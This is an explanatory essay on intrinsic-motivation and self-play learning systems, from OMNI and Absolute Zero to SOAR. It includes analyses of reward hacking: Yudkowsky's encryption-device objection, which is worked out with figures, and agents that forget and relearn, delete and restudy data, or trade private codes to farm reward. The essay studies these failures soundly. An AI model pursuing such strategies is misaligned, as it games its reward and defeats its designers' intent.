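The group's latest system, CARL, intervenes while a pattern is developing. In *The Artificial Experimentalist*, Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026) wanted CARL to create solitons, which are compact patterns that persist and often move, but they left solitons out of the reward. CARL's goal was to keep the total activity on the grid, which they call mass, close to a target. It could add or remove a little mass at each step, usually with a penalty for doing so.

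CARL learned to make solitons as a by-product of holding the mass steady, because the easiest way to do that is to create a pattern that maintains itself. It made solitons more often than simple rules that added or removed mass, and it also succeeded with update rules it had not encountered before. When the target mass was too high for one soliton, it made several.

Compared with HOLMES's accidental finds, this is stronger evidence that an agent can discover things its goals don't specify. But Cvjetko and colleagues chose the mass goal because they expected it to favour solitons, trained CARL on 85 update rules hand-picked for their ability to support solitons, and wrote a separate test to detect them. They acknowledge that the reward, actions and observations encode expert knowledge, and that the mass goal "still reflects a designer's intuition about Lenia".

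CARL draws its goals uniformly from fixed ranges of target mass and cost and from the set of update rules. Cvjetko and colleagues suggest that intrinsic rewards or a more adaptive choice of goals could reduce the need for expert knowledge. CARL could use learning progress to choose which masses to practise, but it couldn't aim for a particular shape or speed unless someone, or some other part of the system, first made that a possible goal.

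## Whether what can be learned is worth learning

A larger task space lets an agent discover more, but it may also contain many tasks that nobody would want it to learn. Learning progress steers the agent away from tasks it has mastered and tasks it can't learn, but the tasks that remain can include any number of pointless ones.

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations. If each arrangement takes a little practice, the agent can always make some progress and may never try anything else.

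Schmidhuber's defence of PowerPlay suggests an answer, which is that a slightly different arrangement of silverware is no longer a new task for a solver that generalises. This works if the learner is good enough, but not for tasks with nothing in common. A pack of cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, and memorising one doesn't help with reciting the next, so an agent rewarded for getting better at reciting could memorise packs forever.

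Compression progress avoids this trap, because a randomly shuffled pack takes about 226 bits to store whether or not the agent has memorised it. But an agent can still make compression progress on trivia that follow rules. It could study the timetables of a million imaginary bus companies, each with its own simple pattern, and learn to store each one in fewer bits.

### How OMNI filters tasks

Zhang and colleagues proposed asking a language model which tasks people would find interesting. They argue that hand-written formulas for novelty or diversity have repeatedly led agents to satisfy the formula with superficial variations. Language models have learned from huge amounts of text in which people write about what interests or bores them, so they might do better. OMNI combines such a model with absolute learning progress:

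1. The program regularly tests the agent on every task and keeps two running averages of its success rate, one slower to change than the other.
2. It corrects for how often random actions succeed, gives extra weight to changes at low success rates, and takes the size of the gap between the two averages as progress.
3. A language model reads a description of the world, some examples of choosing interesting tasks, and a list of what the agent already does well. It then labels other tasks as interesting or boring.
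4. The program multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001 and draws the next tasks at random according to the weights.

Suppose the agent is improving by 10 points on collecting seven pieces of wood and by 2 points on making a stone pickaxe. If the weights were proportional to progress, the agent would practise collecting wood five times as often as making the pickaxe. If the language model labels the wood task boring, its weight falls to 0.01, and the agent practises making the pickaxe 200 times as often as collecting wood.

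The main test used Crafter, with its survival elements removed. Of the game's 22 original tasks, Zhang and colleagues kept the 15 that had nothing to do with survival and counted these as interesting. They added 90 boring tasks that repeated the originals with different numbers, such as collecting two to ten pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent was certain to fail. GPT-3 did the labelling. In a second test, GPT-4 labelled tasks in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent follows up to five instructions in a row, such as going to one object and then picking up another. Each method had ten runs of 100 million steps in each world, and a task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. These are the median results:

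| Tasks learned | Random choice of task | Learning progress | Learning progress with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting (of 15) | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, interesting and boring (of 105) | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI, all (of 1,364) | 1 | 4 | 8 |

Learning progress did far better than random choice, mostly because it kept the agent away from impossible tasks. But it also led the agent to spend time on repeats, which the filter stopped.

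The experimenters decided which tasks were interesting, wrote the examples in the prompt and then scored the agent partly on the tasks they had picked. The results barely changed when they replaced the language model with an oracle that labelled tasks by the experimenters' own criterion. GPT-3 had therefore reproduced their distinction between interesting and uninteresting tasks, which is a narrower achievement than knowing what is worth learning.

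The second row of the table is stronger evidence for the filter. With it, the agent learned roughly 68 of the 90 boring tasks, compared with about 46 without it, even though it hardly ever practised them. The filter would therefore have been worth using even if the only goal were to learn as many tasks as possible. This is probably because an agent that can collect one piece of iron has learned most of what it needs to collect five, so there was little to gain from practising the repeats.

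By "interesting", Zhang and colleagues roughly mean both worthwhile and sufficiently novel. The boring tasks in Crafter were all redundant. In two further versions, they were combinations or rewordings of interesting tasks, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". The filter worked in those versions too, but it only had to recognise that tasks were nearly the same, which doesn't require judging whether any of them is worth doing.

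### Successors that write their own tasks

Zhang and colleagues also tried a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, where GPT-4 proposed what to learn next and wrote code to check for success. That agent learned 13 tasks, while an agent guided by learning progress learned 2 and one that chose at random learned none. However, the other two agents took their tasks from randomly generated sequences of up to ten steps, most of which were too hard, so the comparison measures the ability to propose feasible tasks as much as the ability to propose interesting ones.

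*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to whole environments. One language model proposes a task, and another writes the program for the simulated world and its reward. A check then compares the task with similar ones in an archive and rejects it if it isn't interestingly new. A reinforcement learner practises the accepted task. If the learner fails, the system modifies the task and lets it try again. Both successes and failures go into the archive and influence later proposals.

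In one run, a simulated robot with six possible actions learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, while the check rejected one more as uninteresting. After the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, the system proposed a bridge with both. In a longer run, the researchers skipped the training and assumed the robot would succeed at every task. That run produced 200 rounds of proposals, ranging from kicking balls at moving targets to fetching objects from different floors.

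Faldor and colleagues then removed the requests for interesting tasks and the final check. The tasks became less varied, as measured by a separate model that places similar descriptions close together. The system also scored lower on their measure of progress, but that measure counts a task only if a language model rates it as interesting, which favors a system that asks for interesting tasks. The drop in variety is better evidence, but it comes from only three runs of each version, and more varied tasks aren't necessarily more valuable.

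Recent work on mathematics has a more independent measure of success. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, used one copy of a language model to invent theorems and another to prove them, with a program to check the proofs. The aim was to prove as many as possible of 3,323 target theorems. The inventor's reward for each theorem was

reward = (1 − share of attempts that succeeded) × quality score,

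except that it received nothing for theorems that the prover never proved or that were among the easiest 30%. A third copy of the model supplied the quality score, which was higher for clear theorems related to an unproved target.

Without the quality score, the inventor learned to produce long, convoluted statements. More than 80% of them ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets. The prover could prove more of these statements than of those invented under the full reward, so it had more material to train on, but it proved fewer targets. The researchers extrapolated that it would eventually prove 65.5% of the targets without the score and 67.1% with it. This 1.6-point difference is small, given that Bailey and colleagues treat anything below 1.1 points with caution. A version that also left the targets out of the inventor's instructions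 did no better than training on the targets alone.

The inventor was rewarded for difficulty, which is only a rough substitute for learning progress. *CompassPlay* (2026) points out that two tasks with the same success rate can exercise different skills and help the learner by different amounts. Its method rewards an inventor for problems that would change the solver's weights in a similar direction to the change a set of reference problems would produce.

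These methods address trivia by defining usefulness in terms of something people have supplied. To write their scoring instructions, Bailey and colleagues read the theorems invented in a long trial run, noted what was wrong with them, and told the model to mark such theorems down. The designers' aims clearly entered this system through repeated adjustment.

### Human interest and machine learning

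Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI works in practice but doubt that it will generalise. A language model, in effect, predicts what a person would want to learn next. People and machines learn differently and know different things, so a task that teaches one something may teach the other nothing. For example, a robot that has never handled an object might learn a lot from the silverware.

They also argue that language models have no special insight into the limits of their own compression. A model can judge a topic as it would for anyone else, but it can't tell by introspection whether it is about to understand the topic better. If an open-ended system reaches subjects that people haven't explored, human writing may offer little guidance on which paths are dead ends.

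The mismatch between people and machines is a good reason not to rely on human interest alone. OMNI avoids this by measuring progress from the agent's own record and using the language model only as a filter. But if the filter wrongly labels a useful task boring, the task keeps only a thousandth of its weight, so the agent would rarely get the chance to show that it was learning from it.

The point about insight matters more when a language model chooses tasks without any such record. MAGELLAN's results partly support it, since its estimator worked well only when its language model could learn from the agent's own successes and failures. The model lacked this insight at first but could gain a useful amount of it through training.

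Zhang and colleagues raise a different worry about their own method. A system trained to produce tasks that a language model rates as interesting will probably find tasks that are rated as interesting but aren't. They suggest correcting the model with new human judgements as often as necessary. That may work, but it gives people a permanent role in deciding what the system pursues.

A reward based on progress alone still has the original problem. Even if human interest is a poor guide for machines, an agent with this reward could spend all its time learning bus timetables.

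### The encryption objection

In 2009 Schmidhuber presented his theory at the Singularity Summit, a conference about the future of artificial intelligence. An attendee writing for Discover called the talk "probably my favorite presentation", but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, was less convinced.

In *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a 2016 talk published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky recalls that Schmidhuber proposed better compression of environmental data as the goal to give an AI, arguing that it would lead to science and art. In the question session, Yudkowsky replied that the agent could achieve far more compression by building a device that encrypts a stream of 1s and 0s and later reveals the key. The data would look random until the key appeared, and then the agent could compress nearly all of it at once.

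Schmidhuber's 2008 paper doesn't treat curiosity as a system's whole purpose, so the objection targets a stronger claim than the paper makes. It still applies to any agent with no goal besides curiosity.

Suppose the device contains a million zeros and a random 128-bit key. A cipher stretches the key into a million random-looking bits and combines them with the zeros, and the agent records the result. Then the device displays the key. Suppose also that describing the cipher takes 5,000 bits and saying how to apply it takes another 100. The agent has to describe the cipher only once, so later streams with new keys are cheaper to store:

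| | First stream | Each later stream |
|---|---|---|
| Old compressor (raw stream and key) | 1,000,128 bits | 1,000,128 bits |
| New compressor (key, instructions and any new description of the cipher) | 5,228 bits | 228 bits |
| Compression progress | 994,900 bits | 999,900 bits |

Hardly any activity could give the agent more reward than the device does. If a compressor stores data unchanged whenever it finds no pattern, each recorded bit adds at most about one bit to the compressed history. The agent can be rewarded only once for saving that bit, unless it can forget what it learned and relearn it. Its lifetime reward therefore can't be much larger than the number of bits it records, and the device yields more than 99.9% of that limit.

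The agent gets much less reward for learning physics. Part of any recording of falling apples is noise that no law can compress. Once the agent knows the law of gravity, it needs few bits to encode the next recording from the start, so further learning can save little.

Yudkowsky's broader point is that designers who propose a goal tend to imagine achieving it in ways they already like, such as through science and art. A capable agent searches a much larger set of options and may find one the designer never considered, so its good behaviour when it was less capable is poor evidence of what it will do later.

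### Which replies survive

The agent would benefit from building the device even if that took a year, though an advocate could object that the effort is too great. At the 100,000 bits per second that Schmidhuber estimated for a brain, a million-bit stream takes ten seconds to record. Suppose the agent gains 1,000 bits per second from ordinary science and gives this up for a year to build the device. It loses about 32 billion bits. The device then lets it gain roughly 99,000 bits per second more than before, so it recovers the loss in less than four days. An ordinary computer could do the job, so building the device should take less than a year.

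The effort would deter an agent that lives only briefly or looks only one step ahead. But Schmidhuber wants agents that plan further ahead, and the better an agent plans, the less the effort would deter it.

Another reply is that the agent would already know the key, because it built the device. This is true if the agent chose the key and kept a record of it, since its compressor could then predict the whole stream and would have no bits left to save. But the agent can avoid this by having the device draw the key from physical noise. Then the agent can't predict the bits it records until the key arrives, even if it knows the cipher, knows that the hidden data is all zeros, and knows that a key is coming.

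A designer could refuse to reward the agent for learning secrets that it had arranged to have kept from it. But the designer would then need a rule to distinguish arranging such secrets from running legitimate experiments, in which a scientist also sets up a situation, waits for an unknown result and learns from it. To write that rule, the designer would have to decide which kinds of discovery should count.

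Another reply appeals to computing power. The encrypted stream was never complex in Kolmogorov's sense, because a program of about 5,200 bits could print it. A compressor with unlimited time could find that program by trying every key, so it would save almost no bits when the device revealed the right one. However, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys. If the cipher has no weakness, a machine that tested 10¹⁸ keys per second would need around ten trillion years to try them all, and each extra bit in the key would double that time.

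Cryptographers have a general version of this point. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the output of a strong pseudorandom generator is indistinguishable from true randomness for any observer who lacks the key and whose computing time grows only polynomially. Cryptographers widely assume that such generators exist, though nobody has proved it. If the generators exist, every realistic agent is vulnerable. An agent with unlimited computing power would escape, but the drive couldn't motivate it because, as Schaul and colleagues pointed out, a perfect compressor has no progress left to make.

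Penalising slow programs doesn't help much either. Schmidhuber's alternative score adds the logarithm of the running time, so taking 100 million steps to decode the stream increases the score by about 27 bits.

So these replies fail for a capable agent that plans ahead and is rewarded by the full compression formula. Changing the formula works better. An ideal agent rewarded for information gain about the key can gain only 128 bits from each stream, because its uncertainty about the key was only 128 bits. An agent rewarded for improving its predictions of fresh data gets no reward if every stream has a new key, since the last key doesn't help with the next stream. But it would also get no reward for finding a regularity in old data unless this improved later predictions, and compression progress was attractive partly because it rewards such insights.

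Epiplexity, the measure Finzi and colleagues propose, is another possible repair. It counts the information in the model that best compresses the data within a given computing budget, and excludes whatever still looks random within that budget. Once the agent knows the cipher, another stream and its key would add at most a couple of hundred bits to the model, so an agent rewarded for growth in epiplexity would gain almost nothing from the device. But Finzi and colleagues say epiplexity doesn't indicate whether the structure is relevant to any particular task. The bus timetables contain plenty of structure, so the agent could still be rewarded for collecting them.

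### Worth learning for whom

The most promising definition of "worthwhile" that doesn't refer to anyone's interests is that something is worth learning if it makes other things easier to learn. A machine could measure this without asking people. The Crafter results support the definition, since tasks that people had labelled interesting helped the agent with the other tasks.

An agent that valued learning for how much it helps with other things would still need a way to choose which other things count. Learning the irregular verbs of an invented language makes every book in that language easier to read, but that is valuable only if those books matter. Bailey and colleagues chose 3,323 theorems, and *CompassPlay* used a reference set. A designer could try to avoid choosing by averaging over every computable task, but the average needs a prior to weight the tasks, and different weights would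 make different things worth learning. Leike and Hutter showed that a bad prior can make an agent that acts on it perform very badly.

The choice would hardly matter if people agreed closely enough about what is interesting. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, tested for such agreement in mathematics by examining which theorems people single out in Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked proofs. Contributors mark some theorems as main results, curators put some on lists, and the community gives some of them names. Gangloff fitted a formula to these choices using measurable features, such as the length of a theorem's statement and the depth of the chain of earlier results behind the theorem.

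One shared set of weights kept between 91% and 99% of the formula's predictive power for each of the three groups. The weights also partly carried over to libraries built by other communities. Preferences did not differ distinctly between subfields such as algebra and probability, though individual authors had small, stable preferences. No single feature predicted as well as all the features together. The depth of the chain alone ranked a main result above another theorem in 72.5% of pairs, compared with 78.3% for the full set.

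This is good evidence that interest isn't arbitrary, and that some of it depends on features a machine can measure. But the formula was poor at detecting trivia. For each of 1,467 theorems, a language model wrote duller variants, such as special cases and weaker versions. The formula picked out the real theorem in 33% of cases, compared with 21% for guessing, when it had no clues from the surrounding text, which had been written with that theorem in mind. This small advantage didn't carry over to kinds of variant missing from the training data. A definition's later use by mathematicians predicted its importance better than its form did.

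Gangloff calls the agreement intersubjective, meaning that it holds among the people tested, who all do mathematics today. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suggest that general intelligences, human or artificial, might eventually converge on a shared idea of what is interesting. If they did, designers would have less to argue about, but the idea would still describe only what those minds care about.

A designer can define what is new and learnable for a given agent without mentioning anyone's interests, but can't define what is worth learning without them. Those interests can be the agent's own. A robot that must keep itself running has a reason to learn where the power sockets are, whether or not people care. An agent with no needs and no goals beyond saving bits has no reason to prefer learning about the motions of the planets to learning about imaginary buses, if both save the same number of bits.

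## Whether progress can continue without end

An agent that studies imaginary buses has a great deal to learn, but it could still stop making progress. A short calculation shows how much compression progress a given set of data can provide and what an agent would need to keep making progress.

### A limit on fixed data

Let L(t) be the number of bits that the agent's compressor needs for its history after t rounds of learning, including the bits that describe the compressor itself. If the history stays the same, the reward in each round is the previous length minus the new one. The rewards over T rounds add up to

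[L(0) − L(1)] + [L(1) − L(2)] + … + [L(T−1) − L(T)] = L(0) − L(T).

Every intermediate length is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. In the earlier example of 1,000 alternating digits, the agent earns 960 bits in total whether it finds the 40-bit description in one step or in fifty.

The final code can't be shorter than the Kolmogorov complexity of the history, K, apart from a constant c that depends on the choice of computer. So

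total reward ≤ L(0) − K + c.

Learning progress on a fixed set of tasks has a similar limit. An agent that succeeds at a task 10% of the time can gain at most 90 percentage points on it. With 50 such tasks, it can gain at most 4,500 points in total, if drops in its success rate count against the total. To gain more, it needs new data or new tasks.

### When new data keep arriving

The agent now compares its old and new compressors on a history that includes the latest data. Suppose it starts with nothing and records data for three days:

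| Day | Cost of new data on arrival | Code length before learning | Code length after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 bits | 500 bits | 400 bits | 100 bits |
| 2 | 120 bits | 520 bits | 430 bits | 90 bits |
| 3 | 30 bits | 460 bits | 460 bits | 0 bits |

The rewards add up to 190 bits. The data cost 650 bits on arrival and the final code is 460 bits long, which gives the same 190. The lengths cancel as before, so in general

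total reward = sum of what each new piece cost on arrival − final code length.

Static adds nothing to this total because it takes as many bits to encode in the final code as it did on arrival. Data that follow a law the agent already knows also add nothing, because they take few bits from the start. For the reward to continue, the agent has to keep meeting data that it can encode in fewer bits after learning than before, which requires an endless supply of new structure that this particular agent can find.

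Simple data can leave a learner a lot of room for progress that it never makes. A statistical learner needs about 3.3 bits to encode each digit of π, so the number of bits it could save grows with every digit, but it never saves any of them. A learner that discovers a formula for π saves them all at once and then has nothing more to gain from π.

The total reward is also larger for slow learners. An agent that notices the alternating pattern after 1,000 digits earns about 960 bits. If it takes 10,000 digits to notice, it earns about 9,960, because it encoded 9,000 more digits at one bit each before finding the rule. A large lifetime reward therefore doesn't show that an agent learns efficiently.

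Other learners could supply new structure to learn indefinitely, since their behaviour changes as they learn. However, Belikov warns that communicating agents may earn intrinsic reward by exchanging arbitrary messages, without producing any useful collective behaviour. For example, two agents rewarded for learning progress could keep inventing new private codes and learning them.

### Forgetting and relearning

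An agent might also try to earn the same reward twice. Take the earlier agent whose success at stacking blocks fell from 80% to 60%, and suppose that it then returns to 80%. Whether this cycle pays depends on how the designer treats losses:

| Measure | Forgetting | Relearning | Total for one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed progress | −20 points | +20 points | 0 points |
| Absolute progress | 20 points | 20 points | 40 points |
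| Positive progress only | 0 points | 20 points | 20 points |

After 100 cycles, the agent is no better at stacking blocks, but it has earned 4,000 points if rewarded for absolute progress, or 2,000 if rewarded only for positive progress. If rewarded for signed progress, it has earned a total of zero. If it values later rewards less than immediate ones, each signed cycle gives it a slightly negative total, because the loss comes before the gain.

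An agent that plans to maximise absolute progress would therefore have a reason to forget on purpose. In MAGELLAN this danger is small, because absolute progress only determines which goals the agent practises, while the model that acts is trained to succeed at them. But networks also forget by accident. If practising either of two skills overwrites the other, the agent's performance on both will keep changing by large amounts, and an agent that follows absolute progress could alternate between them forever.

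Signed compression progress prevents this only while the agent keeps its old data. Suppose each imaginary bus timetable takes 1,000 bits to store on arrival and 100 bits once the agent has found its pattern. The agent earns a reward of 900 bits per timetable, but a memory of a million bits fills up after about 10,000 compressed timetables.

If the agent then deletes the oldest timetable and its pattern to make room for each new one, it is not penalised, because the deleted data are no longer part of the comparison. It could study 10,001 timetables in rotation, and the next one it needed would always be the one it had just deleted. It would earn 900 bits per timetable indefinitely without knowing more than it did at the end of the first round. An agent with limited memory can avoid this only if it is designed to recognise material it has already learned and discarded.

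### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A learner can also stop making progress when there is plenty left to learn. In a 2024 paper in Nature, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained neural networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of photograph apart. Accuracy on new tasks fell from about 89% early in the series to 77% by the 2,000th task, roughly what a simple linear network achieves. The later tasks were no harder, but the networks had become worse at learning, which researchers call a loss of plasticity.

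Unlike forgetting, this affects material the network has never seen. It would also mislead an agent that follows its own learning progress, because when the network stops improving, every activity looks either mastered or unlearnable, just as it would if the world had no structure left to learn.

Dohare and colleagues found that networks kept learning when the training method continually reset a small number of little-used units, so long training doesn't inevitably cause this decline. Even with these resets, a network of fixed size can store only a limited amount, so an agent can progress without end only if it grows or keeps finding shorter descriptions of what it knows.

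### Absolute Zero

Since an agent needs new tasks, one approach is to let it make its own, as PowerPlay did. Researchers now do this with language models. One copy or role of the model proposes tasks and another tries to solve them, and both learn from the results.

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model invents and solves small programming puzzles. The solver has to predict a program's output from its input, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. A Python interpreter runs the programs and checks the answers.

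A valid proposed task earns

reward = 1 − share of attempts that succeed,

or zero if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. The solver gets 1 for a correct answer, and the researchers penalise wrong or badly formatted output. With ten attempts, a task solved once earns the proposer 0.9 and a task solved five times earns 0.5. Zhao and colleagues write that tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most, but the formula actually pays most for tasks that the solver rarely manages.

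The researchers gave the language model only one puzzle, a trivial program that returns its input. But the model had already been trained on text and code, and they also gave it the Python interpreter, the three types of puzzle, and instructions to propose something different from earlier examples. They rejected programs that used certain sensitive software packages or gave different outputs when run twice. The second check removes puzzles with unpredictable outputs, which are the equivalent of a noisy television.

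The gains were substantial. These are average scores on outside tests of programming and mathematics, for three sizes of the Qwen2.5-Coder model:

| Parameters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |

The 7-billion-parameter model improved by 15.2 points in mathematics, although it had practised only on programming puzzles. Overall, it scored 1.8 points higher than the best earlier model of its size, which had trained on problems written by people.

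On tests similar to the training puzzles, the two larger models were still improving after 200 training steps, while the smallest seemed to level off. All three could draw on the same possible programs, which suggests that the smallest model was limited by its own capacity. A few hundred steps can't show whether the larger models would have kept improving.

Most of the improvement came from practice on tasks with checked answers, and the reward for proposing tasks contributed little. When the researchers trained the solver but not the proposer, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model fell only from 46.8 to 45.4.

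### Difficulty is not progress

The paper describes a model that proposes tasks to maximise its own learning progress, but the reward is based on how difficult the tasks are, not on how much the solver improves with practice. This assumes that the solver will learn from tasks that are hard but possible, which is reasonable but can be wrong.

Suppose a puzzle asks for the result of a long, scrambled calculation that always gives the same yes-or-no answer. A model that can't follow the calculation has to guess, and it is right half the time however much it practises on such puzzles. The table compares this puzzle with three others. The R-Zero column uses the formula from R-Zero, a system described below, and assumes that the share of matching answers equals the success rate before practice.

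| Type of task | Success before practice | Success after practice | Absolute Zero's reward | R-Zero's reward | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Learnable | 50% | 80% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Hard but learnable | 10% | 40% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Nearly mastered | 90% | 95% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

Both difficulty rewards score guessing the same as the learnable task. They also give different scores to the hard task, which offers as much progress as the learnable one. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) makes a similar criticism of R-Zero's reward in a system that learns to use tools: the reward measures how confused the solver is, but not whether solving the problem would make the solver better at using tools.

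*G-Zero* (2026) uses a different substitute, for open-ended writing where no program can check the answer. Its proposer writes a question and a hint, and gets a larger reward the more the hint changes the other model's response. A long-winded hint could change the response without helping, so the researchers penalized length. They also penalized repeated questions. Even with these penalties, a large change does not prove that anything has been learned.

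### R-Zero and its decline

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, tried to do without an outside checker as well as without given tasks. They made two copies of a model. A "challenger" invents mathematics problems and a "solver" answers each one ten times. Whichever answer appears most often counts as correct. The challenger's reward is

reward = max(0, 1 − 2 × |p − ½| − repetition penalty),

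where p is the share of answers that match the most common one. The repetition penalty is the share of the batch made up of similarly worded questions. A badly formatted question earns nothing. Before training the solver, the researchers keep only questions on which between three and seven of the ten answers agree.

Huang and colleagues followed three sizes of the Qwen3 model and measured their average scores on seven mathematics tests:

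| Parameters | Start | Step 15 | Step 30 | Step 45 | Step 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.77 | 27.39 | 27.15 | 25.05 | 25.15 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.71 | 39.19 | 39.20 | 37.03 | 38.27 |
| 4 billion | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 | 46.52 |

All three models finished well above where they started, but they made most of their gains in the first 15 steps, and each ended below its peak. Larger models peaked later.

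The challenger's questions became harder, as intended. The solver from step 15 answered 59% of that step's questions correctly but only 47% of those from step 45. Meanwhile, the majority answers became less reliable. The researchers used Google's Gemini to check the answers from the largest model's run, and it marked 71% correct at step 15 but only 42% at step 60, so by then the solver was earning reward for wrong answers more often than for right ones.

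Wrong answers don't fully explain the decline, because the smallest model began to get worse when about 71% of its answers were right, while the largest was still improving when 49% were. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on its own output may also lose diversity or amplify its biases. When they used one model for both roles, its score peaked at step 15 and fell to 43.89 by step 60. The usual two-model system reached 49.07 on mathematics with the repetition penalty and 45.76 without it.

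*Survive or Collapse* (2026) traces the main problem to which tasks are admitted to training. With a strict filter, training stayed stable under every reward tested, even one that only measured whether the solver agreed with itself, but without the filter, none of them kept it stable. When the solver was rewarded for agreeing with itself, giving the proposer access to correct answers sped up the collapse, because clean tasks led the solver to a consistent set of wrong answers sooner. R-Zero's filter tests for agreement rather than correctness, which may be why it only delayed the decline.

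### Rewarding a teacher for its student's improvement

Some systems from 2026 measure improvement directly. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) describe one called SOAR in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*. It starts with two copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a teacher and a student. The researchers collected competition problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. The teacher writes easier problems meant to help the student with these hard ones, which the teacher never sees.

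Each round works as follows:

1. The teacher writes several sets of 64 problems, with answers.
2. A student trains on each set for ten short updates.
3. The program tests the student on 64 of the hard problems and rewards the teacher with

reward = trained student's accuracy − starting student's accuracy.

4. The student returns to its starting state. If the teacher's average reward over three rounds exceeds one percentage point, the best trained student becomes the new starting point.

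This reward is learning progress in the full sense, because guessing puzzles, however confusing, earn the teacher nothing on average unless practising on them helps with the real problems. The program averages over several students trained on the same set, because chance affects such small changes in accuracy.

The teacher's problems quadrupled the share of hard problems from MATH, a standard collection, that a student solved in a single attempt, and doubled the share on HARP, another collection. Both gains started from a very low base because the researchers had chosen problems the model couldn't solve. The teacher's problems also helped on a third collection that wasn't used to reward the teacher. SOAR did better than teachers rewarded for difficulty or similar substitutes for student progress, and it avoided the instability and shrinking variety that those methods often produced.

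The teacher's problems helped even when most of its own answers to them were wrong. It mattered more that the problems were clearly posed and suitably structured. A model can therefore set useful exercises for problems that it can't solve itself, which gives reason to hope that a system could teach itself past its present limits.

But the gains levelled off. The teacher's rewards had settled by round 200 on MATH and round 170 on HARP, and no run replaced its starting student more than four times. The telescoping sum also applies here. Each new starting student is more accurate than the last on the same collection of hard problems, so apart from sampling error, the improvements can't add up to more than 100 percentage points. SOAR could keep improving only if a person or another part of the system supplied harder problems. Bailey and colleagues' theorem prover had the same kind of limit, because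 its set of targets was fixed too.

*Sherpa* (2026) applies the same kind of reward to tutoring. A teacher model starts with a problem, which again comes from outside, and a draft solution. It then talks with a simulated student and is rewarded for the student's improvement. *Sherpa* measures what the student can do unaided by testing the same model without the conversation.

Measuring progress this way takes a lot of computation, because the system has to train a student on each set of problems to find out whether the set was any good. *CompassPlay* avoids this training by computing its reward from the solver's weights. It achieved higher average accuracy than Absolute Zero in both programming and mathematics. In formal theorem proving, it took 40% less computing time than a difficulty reward to prove as many theorems over 150 rounds. However, the proposer learned to copy proofs that the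 solver had already found, which the researchers had used both as examples for the proposer and as the reference for its reward. They had to add a novelty reward to reduce the copying.

### Starting from axioms

Mathematics might provide new tasks without anyone having to supply them. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) built an agent called Minimo that begins with only a set of axioms. Its language model starts with random weights, so unlike Absolute Zero's, it has no prior training on mathematics or code. The agent states conjectures and tries to prove them in a formal language whose rules determine what counts as a proof. The program that generates the conjectures allows only well-formed statements.

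Minimo aims for conjectures that are hard but within its ability to prove. It targets a level of difficulty rather than measuring progress, and the target moves as the prover improves. Poesia and colleagues tested the agent separately on propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory, and found that it became better at stating true, challenging conjectures and at finding proofs. A system can therefore make useful tasks for itself without pretraining on human writing, at least in these small domains, though the designers still chose the axioms.

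A fixed set of axioms doesn't have to limit the supply of tasks. In propositional logic, a simple program can settle any statement by checking every combination of true and false values for its variables, although the work may double with each extra variable. But in arithmetic with addition and multiplication, no program can correctly decide, for every statement, whether it is provable. Any prover that always stops will therefore miss some provable statements, and a better prover could always find more.

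This is the best case for progress without end, because a few lines of axioms provide endless tasks and a reliable way to check them. But endless tasks don't guarantee that a learner will keep improving. The next provable theorem may need a proof too long for the learner to find, and many of the theorems within reach may be as pointless as the long strings of alternatives that Bailey and colleagues' inventor produced.

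### What agents do when they choose

Researchers have also tried telling a language model to choose its own activities, with no reward for difficulty or progress. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) did this in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* with an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a small model. The agent could read, write and list files, and save notes for later runs. Its instructions encouraged it to be curious and explore.

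Left alone, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs that tested for perfect squares. These are common exercises in the text that such models learn from. It solved them well but often repeated itself. Sometimes it failed to record that it had finished a task and set itself the same one in the next run. When told to explore, it often read the same files repeatedly. Its tasks were most varied when the researchers had it record each task along with what it did and the result.

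The researchers could also steer the agent by asking for more novel tasks, but it didn't save their advice, so the effect soon wore off. They suggest that the model chose poorly because it had probably never been trained to generate tasks. Their observations are qualitative and come from one small model, so they are weak evidence about what current agents would do.

Much more capable agents did better on the island built by Cloos and colleagues. Over thirty hours, the Claude agents invented sports, set themselves climbing challenges, ran experiments, and returned to old activities with new rules or objects. Some also rested, replying with a single full stop and doing nothing when the program told them to continue. A language model that rated the records of the first ten hours scored agents using Claude Opus 4.7 about five times as high on signs of play as agents using the smaller Haiku 4.5.

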